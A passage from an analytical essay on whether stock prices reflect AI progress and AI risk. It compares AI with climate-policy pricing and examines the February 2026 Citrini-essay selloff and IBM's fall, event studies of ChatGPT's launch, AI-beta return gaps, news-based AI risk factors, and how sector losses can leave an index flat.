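| A binding limit on AI development becomes likely | Fall | Rise |
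| Someone finds a much cheaper way to build the same models | Probably fall | Fall |
| Interest rates rise | Fall | Fall |
| Investors come to fear extinction | Fall | Fall |

Displacement risk and policy risk make the two groups' prices diverge, so these risks are easier to detect by comparing the groups than by looking at an index. Fear of extinction lowers prices in both groups, so the comparison is no better at detecting it than other price ratios.

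The lignite study suggests why chipmakers' shares might hardly move when a government proposes a limit on AI training. Investors might expect an exemption, or public contracts that make up for the lost sales. If so, the shares should fall later, when the exemption comes into doubt. A researcher would also need evidence from a second market that the proposal was a surprise, which electricity futures provided in Germany. Hourly rental prices for AI chips might provide it, since a credible limit on training would reduce demand for the chips.

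On timing alone, investors have less reason to be calm about AI than about climate policy. Many climate targets are decades away. If a company earns level profits forever and investors discount them at 8%, profits after year 30 make up 10% of its value, while profits after year 10 make up 46%. The later profits make up even more of a growing company's value. Investors who took seriously a forecast that AI would replace most software within ten years would therefore have to value software shares much lower.

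The boomerang could also occur in AI. Investors might welcome a government's decision to leave AI unregulated and still expect an accident to bring much harsher rules later. Developers with strong safety practices could then gain on the same day as careless ones, which would puzzle a researcher who expected only the careless firms to gain.

### Where the comparison with climate breaks down

Climate researchers can start from physical quantities. Oil companies report their reserves in barrels, power stations' emissions are measured in tonnes, and researchers can combine these figures with the carbon budget implied by the 2°C target to estimate how much fuel must stay unburned. Nobody has agreed on a comparable budget for AI, or on how to measure a company's exposure to it. One researcher might count the tasks in a company's jobs that a model can perform. A high count is good for shareholders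 if the company can use AI to do those tasks more cheaply, but bad for them if its customers can use AI to do the tasks themselves.

Bauer and colleagues could not predict well which industries would gain from a climate law, even though emissions can be measured in tonnes. Researchers who study AI start with a much vaguer measure of exposure, so when they find no relation between exposure and returns, the measure may be at fault and investors may have priced the risk well.

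The other difficulty is that one piece of AI news can both help and hurt the same company. Suppose a technology company gets 60% of its value from selling software and 40% from renting out data centres. A powerful new model lowers the value of the software business by 10% and raises that of the data centres by 15%. The two changes cancel, so the share price does not change even though investors have revalued both businesses.

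Climate policy can also have mixed effects on a company. RWE owned nuclear plants that would have earned more if the lignite levy raised the price of electricity. But Sen and von Schickfus knew the capacity of each type of plant and roughly what it cost to run, so they could add up the gains and losses to get 18%. An outsider can't do the same calculation for a technology company without knowing how much of its software its customers would replace.

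Sorting the news by subject does not remove the problem. Shen points out that job losses, data-centre construction and environmental costs may move companies in different directions, so their effects could cancel out in a measure that combines them. Companies with only one line of business are easier to interpret. The closest equivalents to a lignite mine in climate finance are firms that sell only accounting software or only rent out AI chips.

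## The view that AI repricing follows stories more than evidence

Comparing sectors helps only if investors trade on facts about the companies in them. On Monday 23 February 2026, shares in several large American companies fell after an essay imagined their decline, and IBM lost 13% after a blog post about an old programming language. Axios' *AI "hot takes" are becoming a market risk* calls such movements "narrative volatility". A sceptic can argue that if fiction can move American Express's share price, share prices measure attention and fear at least as much as informed belief about AI.

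### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research, an investment research firm with a popular newsletter, published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" on Sunday 22 February. It wrote the essay with the investor Alap Shah, in the form of a memo from June 2028 looking back on an economic collapse. The introduction, which OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* reprints, calls it "a scenario, not a prediction".

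Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, summarises the essay's scenario. AI agents replace software engineers, financial advisers and middle managers. Companies spend the saved wages on more AI, which lets them lay off more people. The laid-off workers spend less, and nothing stops the cycle. Unemployment reaches 10.2% and the S&P 500 falls 38%. Formerly well-paid borrowers default on their share of $13 trillion of mortgages, and software companies default on their loans because customers now write their own programs.

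Part of the reasoning is that card networks and delivery apps earn money from inconveniences that AI agents might remove. For example, Shah expects that an agent booking a flight would use a direct payment system instead of a credit card that charges fees, according to Financial Express' *Who is Alap Shah?*.

The essay reached an audience that was already nervous. Fortune (2026) reported that another essay, published earlier that month by the AI executive Matt Shumer, had drawn 85 million views. It compared the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached the United States.

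### Separating the causes of Monday's falls

DoorDash, American Express, Uber and Mastercard, all mentioned in the essay, fell by 4% or more, according to Axios. IBM fell 13.2%, its largest daily drop since October 2000 (Reuters, *IBM posts steepest daily drop since 2000*, 2026). Anthropic had just published a post about using Claude Code, its programming tool, to modernise software written in COBOL, a language that banks, insurers and governments still use on IBM's mainframe computers.

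The essay came first and was public before the New York market opened at 9:30 on Monday. *Viral '2028 Global Intelligence Crisis' Report Models Potential AI-Driven S&P 500 Crash* (Turakhiya, 2026) was covering it as market news by 10:34. Anthropic's post appeared on Monday morning, according to SiliconANGLE's *IBM, DoorDash shares drop as tech selloff continues* (2026), which gives no hour. Closing prices therefore can't separate the effects of the two. Minute-by-minute prices could, because the essay could have lowered prices from the opening, while the post can only have affected IBM's shares once it was online.

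Comparing companies is more helpful. DoorDash and Uber don't sell COBOL services, so the post gave investors no reason to sell those shares. IBM makes most of the machines that run COBOL. Accenture and Cognizant, which help customers replace it, fell 6% and 6.6%. A fund of software shares fell 4.8% the same day, and IBM fell 8.4 percentage points more than the fund. If IBM would have fallen as much as the fund without the post, the post accounts for that difference. This estimate is rough because the post may have lowered the fund's price too.

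The fall in the whole market is harder to explain. The S&P 500 lost 1% and the Dow Jones index 1.7%. DePorre (2026), writing that afternoon, mainly blamed the Citrini essay. But after the Supreme Court struck down most of his earlier tariffs, President Trump had announced a 10% duty on all imports and then raised it to 15%. The European Union and India had responded by suspending trade talks. Only 27% of shares rose that day, which would fit a tariff scare as well as an AI scare.

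### How little of the news was new

*COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) says that Anthropic's Claude Code can map how the parts of an old program depend on each other, document what they do and identify risks. Anthropic expects this to shorten modernisation from years to "quarters". The post leaves the important decisions to human engineers and announces no new model or customer.

Investors could have known most of this already. Anthropic had held a webinar on modernising financial companies' old systems in August 2025. The Jefferies analyst Brent Thill pointed out in Financial Express' *From crash to comeback* that IBM had offered its own AI tool for translating COBOL into the newer language Java for over two years. Any threat such a tool posed to IBM's mainframes therefore existed before the post.

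The post also arrived after weeks of selling. IBM's shares were down 27% for February by Monday's close, according to Bloomberg's *IBM shares sink most in 25 years* (2026). Removing Monday's 13.2% leaves

1 − 0.73 / 0.868 = 0.16

so they had already lost about 16% that month. On the Friday before, Anthropic had introduced a security feature and cybersecurity shares had dropped. By Monday, investors may have been reacting to the pattern of Anthropic's announcements more than to the details of this one.

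### An event study of the week

*AI Agents in Financial Markets*, by Gong (2026) of University College London, includes a small event study of these days. Gong divides 31 companies into three groups. Eight are "service vendors", including IBM, Accenture and Cognizant, which earn money from old computer systems or from modernising them. Sixteen are banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems. The other seven are large software and infrastructure companies, such as Microsoft and Salesforce, and the average return of these seven is the benchmark.

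Gong centres the study on Tuesday 24 February. Subtracting the returns for Tuesday and Wednesday from those for all three days gives Monday's abnormal return:

| Group | Monday 23 February | 24–25 February | 23–25 February | 19–27 February |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service vendors | −5.5% | −0.9% | −6.4% | −7.6% |
| Financial companies | −2.9% | +0.3% | −2.6% | −4.8% |
| Software companies (benchmark) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

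Nearly all of the vendors' three-day fall came on Monday. IBM's 13.2% fall contributed a lot, lowering the average return of the eight vendors by 1.65 points. IBM's shares had regained about 5% by mid-morning on Tuesday, but the vendors as a group recovered nothing relative to software companies over the next two days.

The zeros in the last row only reflect the choice of benchmark. Software shares fell heavily on Monday, and the table omits any losses the vendors shared with them. Trading volume rose almost as much for the software companies as for the vendors. Gong infers that the news drew attention everywhere but that investors lowered prices mainly where AI threatened revenue. The volume figures support the claim about attention, but the table can't establish the claim about prices because the benchmark consists of companies that AI also threatened.

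Gong expected companies that use old systems to suffer less than the vendors, or even to gain, because modernisation would become cheaper. They did suffer less, but they still fell relative to software companies. That fits Citrini's story of mortgage defaults and lost card fees better than it fits the COBOL post, and the group includes American Express. However, the financial companies fell by a similar 3.1% around 5 March, when Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs, while the vendors hardly moved. Bank and software shares may have been diverging that month for other reasons.

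Gong also tests whether share prices fell further at companies that mention old systems more often in their official filings, and finds no significant relation after allowing for each company's group. But this regression doesn't match the table. The group averages and their standard errors imply that group membership alone explains about 44% of the variation in returns, so a regression that includes it should explain at least that much. Gong reports 17%. Because of this mismatch, the averages are safer to use than the regression.

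Gong calls the study exploratory and acknowledges its small sample and simplified benchmark. The study is decent evidence that service vendors' shares fell further than software companies' on Monday. It can't show whether investors were revaluing the companies sensibly or panicking, because both would produce the same first-day fall.

### Forecasts and expert opinion

MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, reported in *Markets in Focus* (2026) that forecasts of short-term earnings growth for American software companies rose throughout February. Analysts might have been expected to lower those forecasts if AI were about to take the companies' customers. MSCI also found that investors had marked down the whole industry and distinguished little between the companies in it. This is better evidence for the sceptics than the size of the fall, because shares in a company whose customers could replace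 its product in an afternoon should have fallen much further than shares in one whose product runs a hospital.

Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities disputed the Citrini scenario in a report that Lichtenberg describes. He noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on a year earlier. He argued that replacing office workers on Citrini's scale would take far more computing power, whose price would rise until people were cheaper for some tasks. AI would also lower prices, so customers could buy more, and the owners of AI companies would spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. In his view, total spending could collapse only if wages disappeared and the owners did nothing with their profits.

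The technology analyst Paul Kedrosky partly defended Citrini by pointing to Engels' pause, a period in late 18th and early 19th century Britain when output per person grew while wages stagnated. The example shows that workers can miss out on growth for decades. It is much weaker evidence for a 38% fall in share prices, because the gains that workers missed went to profits.

The Kent Clark Center, which polls economists, asked its panel of finance professors whether an AI-driven productivity boom in services over the next five years would substantially reduce the current valuations of companies with many white-collar employees. The Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry* reports that, weighted by confidence, 61% were uncertain, 10% agreed, 21% disagreed and 8% strongly disagreed. Panel member Anil Kashyap thought Citrini had assumed that large organisations would respond much faster than is plausible.

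The poll question was about companies that employ office workers, which may gain if AI does the same work more cheaply. The February selling hit companies that sell software and services to those employers. An expert could disagree with the panel's statement and still think IBM and Salesforce were overpriced. The poll still suggests that nobody has a reliable way to work out the right price, so a vivid essay can have a large influence.

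### Why prices can fall while forecasts rise

Analysts' forecasts usually cover a year or two, while a share price also reflects the profits investors expect in all later years. Suppose a company earns level profits forever and investors discount them at 8% a year. The next two years of profits make up 14% of the share's value, and profits after year five make up 68%. If analysts raise their forecasts for the next two years by 5%, the share gains 0.7%. If investors also come to expect profits after year five to be 20% lower, the share loses 13.6%. The net fall is 12.9%, about as much as IBM lost.

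Rising forecasts are therefore weak evidence that investors were wrong about software. Kedrosky distrusts analysts for a separate reason. He told Axios that banks hold back their concerns about AI shares because they want to handle AI companies' stock-market listings. That might explain why investors turned to independent writers like Citrini, but it doesn't explain why analysts would hide bad news about software companies.

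An essay without new facts can still contain useful reasoning. Many investors knew that AI agents were improving and that card networks charge fees, but fewer had asked what would happen when agents did the shopping. Prices could also fall without investors believing the whole scenario. If a share would lose half its value in Citrini's scenario, a 5% fall requires the scenario's probability to rise by only ten percentage points. The S&P 500 loses 38% in the scenario, so a 1% fall requires a rise of about three points, or somewhat more because Citrini measures the 38% from a later, higher peak.

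This defence is a problem for anyone who trusts market prices. Either the essay rightly lowered the price of American Express by combining public facts that the earlier price did not reflect, or the earlier price was right and the fall was a mistake. EntreMed raised the same problem when its shares soared after a newspaper story about a treatment that *Nature* had described months before. In either case, a steady price on a given day is weak evidence that investors have thought a danger through.

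Even traders who consider the scenario absurd have a good reason to sell and buy back later if they expect other people to panic. Shah told Bloomberg that he had expected only a small reaction.

### IBM five months later

If investors overreacted, prices should recover once the fear passes, and IBM's did for a while. The 20 February price below is calculated from Monday's close and the percentage fall.

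| Date in 2026 | IBM share price |
|---|---|
| 20 February, close | about $257 |
| 23 February, close | $223.35 |
| 16 June | $268.71 |
| 13 July, close | $290.23 |
| 14 July, during the day | $215.67 |

*Buy, Hold, or Sell* (Sirois, 2026) reports that by mid-June IBM's shares were trading above their price before the February post. By 13 July they were up 30% from the February low. IBM then announced that its second-quarter revenue would be about $17.2 billion, below the $17.9 billion analysts had expected, and the shares fell 26% in a morning (Mint, *IBM shares plunge 26% after Q2 earnings forecast falls short of estimates*).

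IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, attributed July's shortfall to customers rushing to buy servers, storage and memory before prices rose, and to several large deals that had not closed on time. IBM had recovered about a third of the delayed deals by 23 July, he said in *IBM CEO addresses Wall Street tech panic* (Colombo, 2026). Mainframes were part of the shortfall, as February's sellers might have expected, but Krishna didn't blame customers abandoning COBOL. He did have a motive to call the problem temporary. The AI boom had made memory scarce, so AI did hurt IBM, though not in the way that February's sellers feared.

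The spring recovery doesn't prove that investors panicked in February either. IBM's mainframe hardware revenue rose 51% in the first quarter, according to Protos' *IBM just had its worst day since Black Monday*. Investors who had reasonably feared a sudden loss of mainframe customers would have raised their valuation on that news, so the recovery is weaker evidence of overreaction than it would be if no good news had arrived.

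A single stock is also too noisy to settle the question. If IBM's daily return typically differs by 2% from the return predicted from the market's movements, the gap will typically reach about 20% over the nearly 100 trading days between 23 February and 13 July. That is more than the 13.2% IBM lost on 23 February.

A lasting fall would be ambiguous too, because a false story can keep frightening investors for years. Investors may even have reacted too little, since Didisheim and colleagues found that they tend to underreact to negative topics. A better test would follow companies for at least a year after every day on which an essay or a product launch sent their shares down. If the shares usually recovered without better profits, the stories had pushed them too low. If profits later fell at the companies whose shares had fallen most, investors had seen something that the short-term forecasts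 missed. The test would need many such days, spread over several years, because the scares of February 2026 came within weeks of each other and hit many of the same companies.

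## Whether returns track firms' exposure to AI progress and AI risk

The scares of February 2026 involved too few companies and too few days to show whether investors act on real beliefs about AI. A stronger test measures the AI exposure of thousands of companies in advance and then compares their returns. If investors have thought about how AI will affect each company, the most exposed shares should move furthest on AI news and stay at the new price. If investors are reacting to stories, those moves should reverse when public attention shifts. If people buy AI shares as insurance, those shares should earn less than others on average, because their owners accept lower returns in exchange for protection.

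### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In *Generative AI and Firm Values*, Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024) estimated how much of each American company's work such a tool could speed up, and compared share returns over the two weeks after the release.

Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang had a language model score each of the 19,265 tasks that O*NET, a US Department of Labor database, lists for 923 occupations. In the first version of their paper (2023), they counted a task as exposed if access to a tool like ChatGPT would at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They averaged the task scores for each occupation, then used millions of public employee profiles, such as those on LinkedIn, to estimate how many people each company employed in each occupation. Suppose 60% of a publisher's staff are proofreaders, with 80% of their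 tasks exposed, and 40% are van drivers, with 5% exposed. The publisher's score is 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.50.

Over the 11 trading days from 30 November to 14 December, shares in the most exposed fifth of companies beat those in the least exposed fifth by 0.44 percentage points a day, or almost 5% in total. The two groups had not obviously diverged beforehand, and the gap did not close afterwards. In the first version of the paper, it had grown to more than 9% by the end of March 2023. This counts against the idea that investors were only briefly excited by a story, at least over four months.

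Comparing whole sectors would have missed much of this. A company's industry explains only 31% of the variation in exposure, and the gap in returns also appeared between companies in the same industry. For example, finance shares did badly after the launch, but the most exposed finance companies still beat the least exposed ones.

Shareholders seem to have benefited from exposure because it hurt employees. After the launch, occupations with exposure one standard deviation higher had 8% fewer job advertisements and 0.6% lower hourly wages. The effect was stronger where AI could do a job's core tasks, as with proofreaders, than where it could do only supplemental ones, as with financial managers. Analysts raised their earnings forecasts for exposed companies, and profits did rise. The risk that AI will displace workers can therefore raise share prices.

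Companies with more data gained more from the same level of exposure. Eisfeldt and colleagues argue that data, such as years of customer-service records, helps a company use AI, and that new competitors cannot easily copy this data. If they could, competition might soon turn the savings from AI into lower prices for customers.

But a high score isn't always good for a company. IBM had the highest exposure among the largest American companies in the 2023 version, yet its shares fell 13% in February 2026 because investors feared that AI would do the work IBM sells.

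The study also depends on a single event. On the day of ChatGPT's launch, Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell signalled smaller interest-rate rises, and the S&P 500 gained about 3%. Shares in companies that employ mostly office workers may react more strongly to interest rates than shares in companies that employ mostly drivers. Eisfeldt and colleagues adjust for each share's usual response to the market and other common influences, which removes part of this problem but probably not all of it.

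### Returns and the weekly use of AI

*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) measures how much people use AI each week rather than relying on one launch. The data come from OpenRouter, a company that passes customers' requests to more than 400 language models, and cover 380 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write) between January 2024 and April 2026. OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use, and software developers are probably overrepresented among its customers.

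Borri and colleagues combine the weekly growth in tokens, spending and active users into one number, the AI factor. They then add it to the line that event studies use:

R = a + b × (market return) + c × (AI factor)

Here c is the share's AI beta, or how strongly the share moves with AI use after allowing for the market. They estimated it from the previous 13 weeks of returns. Every week from March 2024 to March 2026, they sorted about 3,400 American companies into fifths by AI beta. Over the following week, the top fifth earned 60.4 basis points more than the bottom fifth on average.

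The table gives the gap for several versions of the test. A value above 2 in the last column is statistically significant by the usual standard.

| Version of the test | Weekly gap, basis points | Gap divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 60.4 | 2.85 |
| Every company counts equally, whatever its size | 29.3 | 1.89 |
| No weeks with a release by a leading AI developer | 34.3 | 2.15 |
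| Betas allow for the returns of chip makers | 35.0 | 1.75 |
| Betas use only closed models, such as Claude and GPT | 51.6 | 2.52 |
| Betas use only open-weight models, which anyone can download | 23.0 | 1.30 |
| Developed markets abroad | 10.0 | 2.52 |
| Emerging markets | 5.0 | 1.32 |

The gap is largest for heavy use of the best models, where one would expect investors to care most. It is weaker when the betas account for chip makers' returns. Also adjusting the returns for the standard influences on share prices reduces the gap to 26 basis points, which is no longer significant, so the boom in chip shares may explain part of the result.

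Borri and colleagues also studied 29 model releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. From the day of a release to five trading days later, shares with high AI betas beat those with low ones by 1.7%, or by 0.9% after adjusting for the standard influences on returns. Twenty-nine releases are better evidence than a single launch, but the result is less striking because, at 60.4 basis points a week, a gap of about 0.7% would have built up over any six trading days. Some of the gain also came before the announcement, perhaps because of leaks.

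AI betas can be surprising. High-technology companies have an average close to zero, while retailers have the highest average. AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, has the highest AI beta in the S&P 500, and the vaccine maker Moderna has the lowest. The beta of AMD, which makes AI chips, is among the most negative.

Some of this is probably noise, because 13 weeks is a short time. If a share's weekly return typically varies by 6% for other reasons, chance alone will produce an apparent response to an ordinary change in the AI factor of typically 6 / √13, or about 1.7 percentage points. The average response in the top fifth is 2.9 points, so many companies in it may belong in other fifths, and one company's AI beta in a single quarter is unreliable. Misplaced companies would usually narrow the return gap, though, so noise probably doesn't explain the 60.4 basis points.

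AI betas are also only weakly correlated with the task scores. When Borri and colleagues converted their betas into scores for occupations, the correlation with each of the existing task-based measures, including Eisfeldt's, was below 0.08 in absolute value. The conversion relies partly on industry averages, which hide most of the differences between companies. Even so, two studies can both report that returns track AI exposure when the companies they classify as exposed are quite different.

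### Why a return gap is not proof of a risk premium

The gap of 60.4 basis points a week between AI-sensitive and insensitive shares more likely arose because AI progress exceeded investors' expectations than because investors demanded a risk premium. The gap comes to 31 percentage points a year before compounding, about five times the premium investors might ask for holding shares instead of safe assets.

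Suppose two shares each cost $100, and investors expect 8% a year from both. Over two years AI advances faster than investors had forecast, so they raise their estimate of one company's future profits by 40%. That company's share ends at $163.30 and the other at $116.64. Their two-year returns differ by 47 percentage points, although investors never demanded a higher return from either share, and someone who buys them now should still expect 8% a year from both.

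Borri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and point out that a gap of 34.3 basis points remains when they exclude the weeks of major releases, so the premium does not come only from reactions to new models. But investors also learn about AI in other weeks, from earnings reports, chip orders and plans for data centres, and the test does not rule out surprises from those sources.

Settling the question with more data would take a very long time. The figures in the table imply that the weekly gap typically strays about 2.2 percentage points from its average. A true premium of 3 points a year, which would be large, would amount to about 6 basis points a week, and distinguishing that from zero would take around 110 years of returns. Two years of data can reveal only enormous gaps, which usually reflect surprises rather than a premium that investors expected.

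For the same reason, these returns don't refute the view that people buy AI shares as insurance. In Chen's model, AI shares earn less than others in years without a sudden jump in AI productivity. From 2024 to 2026 they earned more, but that could be because investors kept revising their expectations of AI upwards.

### Shocks common to AI shares

The same news can point to both faster AI progress and greater danger, so a measure of AI risk has to separate them. In *Measuring AI-Driven Risk with Stock Prices*, Campos-Martins (2024) looks for days when AI-related shares all moved unusually far. Her sample covers 15 American companies, including Apple, Nvidia, Intel and IBM, from March 2004 to March 2024.

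For each share, she removes the part of the daily return explained by the S&P 500 and the group's average. She divides the rest by the share's normal volatility at the time and squares the result, so an ordinary day scores about 1. High scores for many shares on the same day suggest a common shock. Squaring removes the sign, so a breakthrough counts as much as a disaster.

To isolate AI, she estimates the shocks that these shares have in common with funds covering all eleven sectors of the American economy. After scaling those out, she looks for common shocks again. The table lists the three largest remaining shocks and, for each, a large share-price movement at one of her 15 companies that day.

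| Date | Average return of the AI shares | S&P 500 | A large movement in one company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 April 2016 | +1.6% | 0.0% | AMD rose by about half |
| 24 July 2020 | −1.1% | −0.6% | Intel fell about 16% |
| 12 July 2018 | +0.5% | +0.9% | Broadcom fell about 14% |

Campos-Martins links the July 2020 shock to OpenAI's language model GPT-3, and the July 2018 shock to an AI testing platform from Accenture and a new European Union expert group on AI. She links other large shocks to acquisitions, product launches and policy announcements, but admits that news matching the dates is hard to find.

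Ordinary company news matches these shocks better. Intel disclosed its manufacturing delays on the evening of 23 July 2020. AMD's shares jumped in 2016 just after it announced a licensing deal in China, and Broadcom's fell in 2018 just after it agreed to buy a software company. Because the method squares each movement, a large move in one company's shares can look like a shock to all the companies. If one of 14 shares moves ten times as far as usual and the others move normally, the average score is (100 + 13) / 14, or about 8. Campos-Martins herself attributes one of the largest shocks in her first list, from July 2004, to a 27% fall in Salesforce's shares after a profit warning.

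The final estimates also show almost no sensitivity to AI shocks for Nvidia and none for Salesforce or Tesla, which she calls surprising. Nvidia sells most of the AI chips, so a measure of AI risk should probably show some sensitivity there. The index seems to measure turbulence in large technology shares, of which AI is only one cause.

### Newspaper coverage of AI risk

Campos-Martins prefers prices to newspapers because newspapers report people's fears as well as events. But that makes newspapers useful for testing whether fear affects prices. Yanhui Shen, following earlier work on climate news, collected 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 that contained both an AI term and a word such as "threat" or "crisis". Such articles rose from 0.31% of the newspaper's output in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025.

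A statistical model grouped words that tend to appear together into 18 topics. Shen read a sample of articles from each topic, kept the 14 that dealt with AI risk often enough, and matched them by meaning to the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue that sorts 1,725 risks into seven domains. The topics matched only four domains: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm. For each of the four, Shen built a daily measure of coverage and kept the part that earlier days did not predict.

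To test whether a risk is priced, Shen first estimates how strongly each share responds to unexpected coverage of the risk, usually from three months of daily returns. Shen then checks whether shares that respond more strongly earn different returns in the following month. If they consistently do, investors may be demanding compensation for the risk.

Of the four risks, only misinformation passed. The fifth of shares most sensitive to it earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month more than the least sensitive fifth, after adjustment for the standard influences on returns. Without the adjustment, the gap was 0.43% and not statistically significant. The gap was significant in only 24 of 75 versions of this comparison, even at the lenient 10% level. Support was stronger in a regression that considers all four risks together, which gave a significant result in all 30 versions. But those versions use mostly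 the same shares and months, so they are far from 30 independent confirmations.

The measured sensitivities were also unstable. When Shen formed the groups, the sensitivities of the top and bottom fifths differed by 0.0915. In the next month, when the groups earned the returns in question, the difference was only 0.0044, about 5% as large. For the gap in returns to be compensation for risk, investors would have to demand a large extra return for a very small difference in exposure.

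### What the misinformation factor measures

Despite its name, the "misinformation" factor is closer to a measure of policy risk than of false information. It comes from one topic, which covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms. Its later peaks came with news such as the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order on AI, voluntary safety promises by technology companies and the Bletchley Declaration, an international statement on AI safety.

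Yanhui Shen interprets a rise in the factor as good news, because new rules make it clearer what companies may do. On this reading, shares that gain when policy becomes clearer offer little protection when it becomes uncertain, so investors want a higher return for holding them. The companies most sensitive to the factor invest more than others, which fits this explanation because companies with large investment plans have more to gain from knowing the rules. Shen named misinformation in advance as the risk most likely to affect companies across the whole market, but did not predict the direction of the effect and proposed this explanation after seeing the result.

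*Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* (Kris Shen, 2025) treats the same executive order as bad news. It measures a company's AI exposure by how often managers and analysts use AI terms on its conference calls. In the ten trading days after Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, the companies whose calls mentioned AI most did 1.84% worse than those whose calls mentioned it least. After ChatGPT's launch, they had done 1.49% better.

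The two reactions came from different companies. When Kris Shen left out large companies, the loss after the order shrank, and when Shen left out small ones, the gain after ChatGPT shrank. Kris Shen concludes that regulation matters most to large companies that already depend on AI, while smaller ones just starting to use it mainly see an opportunity. Both Shens could be right if the order hurt the large AI companies and made planning easier for others. It is hard to be confident about either effect from one order and one launch.

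Kris Shen also finds that from 2009 to 2024, companies that talked a lot about AI earned 0.67% to 0.99% a month more than others when companies were weighted by size, but earned less when they were weighted equally. Large technology companies did very well in those years, so the higher returns might again reflect a series of good surprises.

To avoid that problem, Kris Shen also estimated expected returns from option prices, which do not depend on how a share later performed. The gap was still 0.45% to 0.73% a month. This is better evidence of a premium than past returns, but the formula converts the volatility implied by options into an expected return, so any volatile share would get a high estimate, whether or not investors worried about AI rules. Estimates from analysts' earnings forecasts gave mixed results.

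### Data breaches and lawsuits

In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) study how careless use of AI might harm the companies using it. They rank non-technology companies by ESG ratings, which assess how well a company handles environmental, social and governance matters. From the day before ChatGPT's launch to ten trading days after it, the lowest-rated fifth had abnormal returns of −2.9% and the highest-rated fifth about +1.0%.

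The poorly rated companies did much worse if they were also highly exposed to AI. The social part of the rating accounted for this pattern, especially the scores for data privacy and security. That makes sense, since a company that already handles customer data badly could do more damage with AI. Low ratings before the launch also predicted cyberattacks and data breaches in 2023 and 2024.

Analysts did not change their earnings forecasts for these companies, but options that protect against a large fall in their shares became relatively more expensive. Ceccarelli and Wang conclude that investors had begun to demand a higher return for the risk of a sudden large loss. They found a similar pattern in November 2023, when OpenAI's board unexpectedly removed its chief executive, Sam Altman. This is a useful second test because investors learned little from his removal about how productive AI would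 be.

Their long-run evidence is less convincing. Among companies highly exposed to AI, buying the lowest-rated shares and shorting the highest-rated ones would have gained about 55% over 2023 and 2024, which they see as compensation for the risk. But a small fall in price implies only a small increase in the return investors demand. If a company earns level profits forever and investors discount them at 8%, a 4% fall in its share price raises the return to 8.33%, an increase of about a third of a point a year. Nearly all of the 55% must therefore have another cause.

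Their main result comes from the same two weeks that Eisfeldt and colleagues studied and that Kris Shen used for the opportunity shock. If something else moved share prices in early December 2022, it could have affected all three results.

### Why none of these tests measures catastrophic risk

The studies give good evidence that investors distinguish between companies when AI advances, and weaker evidence that they respond to AI regulation and the risk of data breaches. All of these can help one company and hurt another. Extinction would hurt all companies equally, so the probability investors assign to it cancels out of the ratio between two companies' stock prices and cannot be found by comparing them.

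The absence of a safety factor in Yanhui Shen's results is weak evidence about what investors believe. The collection has articles on AI safety, including one about an AI pioneer's fear of human extinction. But the statistical model did not group them into a topic that resembled the catalogue's description of AI system failures, and the matching method sets weak matches to exactly zero, so there was no safety factor to test. Someone could build a factor from safety articles picked out by hand, but it would show only which shares do better or worse than others when newspapers write about the danger.

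A disaster that left survivors could affect relative stock prices, but researchers would first need to know which companies would come through it best. Finer could use companies' locations to judge this for the Cuban Missile Crisis. The AI measures don't indicate which companies would still be in business after, for example, an AI system had disabled the power grid. A task score shows which companies have staff that AI could replace, and an ESG rating may show which are likely to leak customer data.

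AI betas could even wrongly predict the direction in which a share would move after a serious AI accident. They are estimated from ordinary weeks, when growing use of AI tends to benefit the companies that supply it. After an accident, governments might shut those companies' data centres first, so shares with high AI betas could fall furthest. More data from ordinary weeks would not reveal this.

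The premium for such a risk could also be too small to detect. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year of an AI disaster that halves the price of exposed shares and doesn't affect others. To break even on average, investors would need only about half a percentage point more a year from the exposed shares. In weekly returns as noisy as these, a 3-point premium would take 110 years to detect. A premium one-sixth that size would take 36 times as long, or about 4,000 years, because the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the premium.

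## Whether sector losses can leave the index calm

A simple calculation shows how large the losses behind a level index can be. Suppose software companies make up 10% of an index and their shares fall 30%, while chip makers make up 15% and their shares rise 20%. If all other shares stay where they are, the index changes by

0.10 × (−30%) + 0.15 × 20% = −3% + 3% = 0

These weights are close to real ones. Software had passed 10% of the S&P 500 by the end of 2023, and chip makers rose from about 5% in 2022 to 16.67% in April 2026, according to Nasdaq Dorsey Wright's *Semis Take Over Tech* (2026). Chip makers had reached 19% by 30 June 2026, according to S&P Dow Jones Indices.

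The weights shift as prices move. After the changes in the example, software makes up 7% of the index and chip makers 18%, so the index is less sensitive to losses in software and more sensitive to losses at chip makers. If chip makers then fell 16.7%, losing their whole gain, their fall would take 3% off the index, and software shares would have to rise 43% to make up for it.

Gains elsewhere can also offset a sector's losses within a single day. On a Friday in June 2026, the Philadelphia index of chip makers was down 4.7% by mid-afternoon while the S&P 500 was little changed, according to Bloomberg's *Stocks Waver as Wall Street Rotation Gains Speed*. If the chip makers in the S&P 500 fell by as much, they lowered the index by about 0.9%, so its other members must have risen by about 1.1% on average. A version of the S&P 500 that weights every company equally reached a record high. A week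 later, the chip index lost 12% in two trading days while the Dow Jones index set a record (Constantin, 2026, *AI chip stocks lost 12% in two days*).

### Measuring dispersion

Dispersion is how far individual shares move apart while the index stays in place. It can be calculated as the typical gap between a share's return and the index's return, with larger companies counting for more. In the software and chip example, the index's return is zero, so the dispersion is

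√(0.10 × 30² + 0.15 × 20² + 0.75 × 0²) = √150 = 12.2 percentage points

If no share had moved at all, the index would have been just as flat, but dispersion would have been zero.

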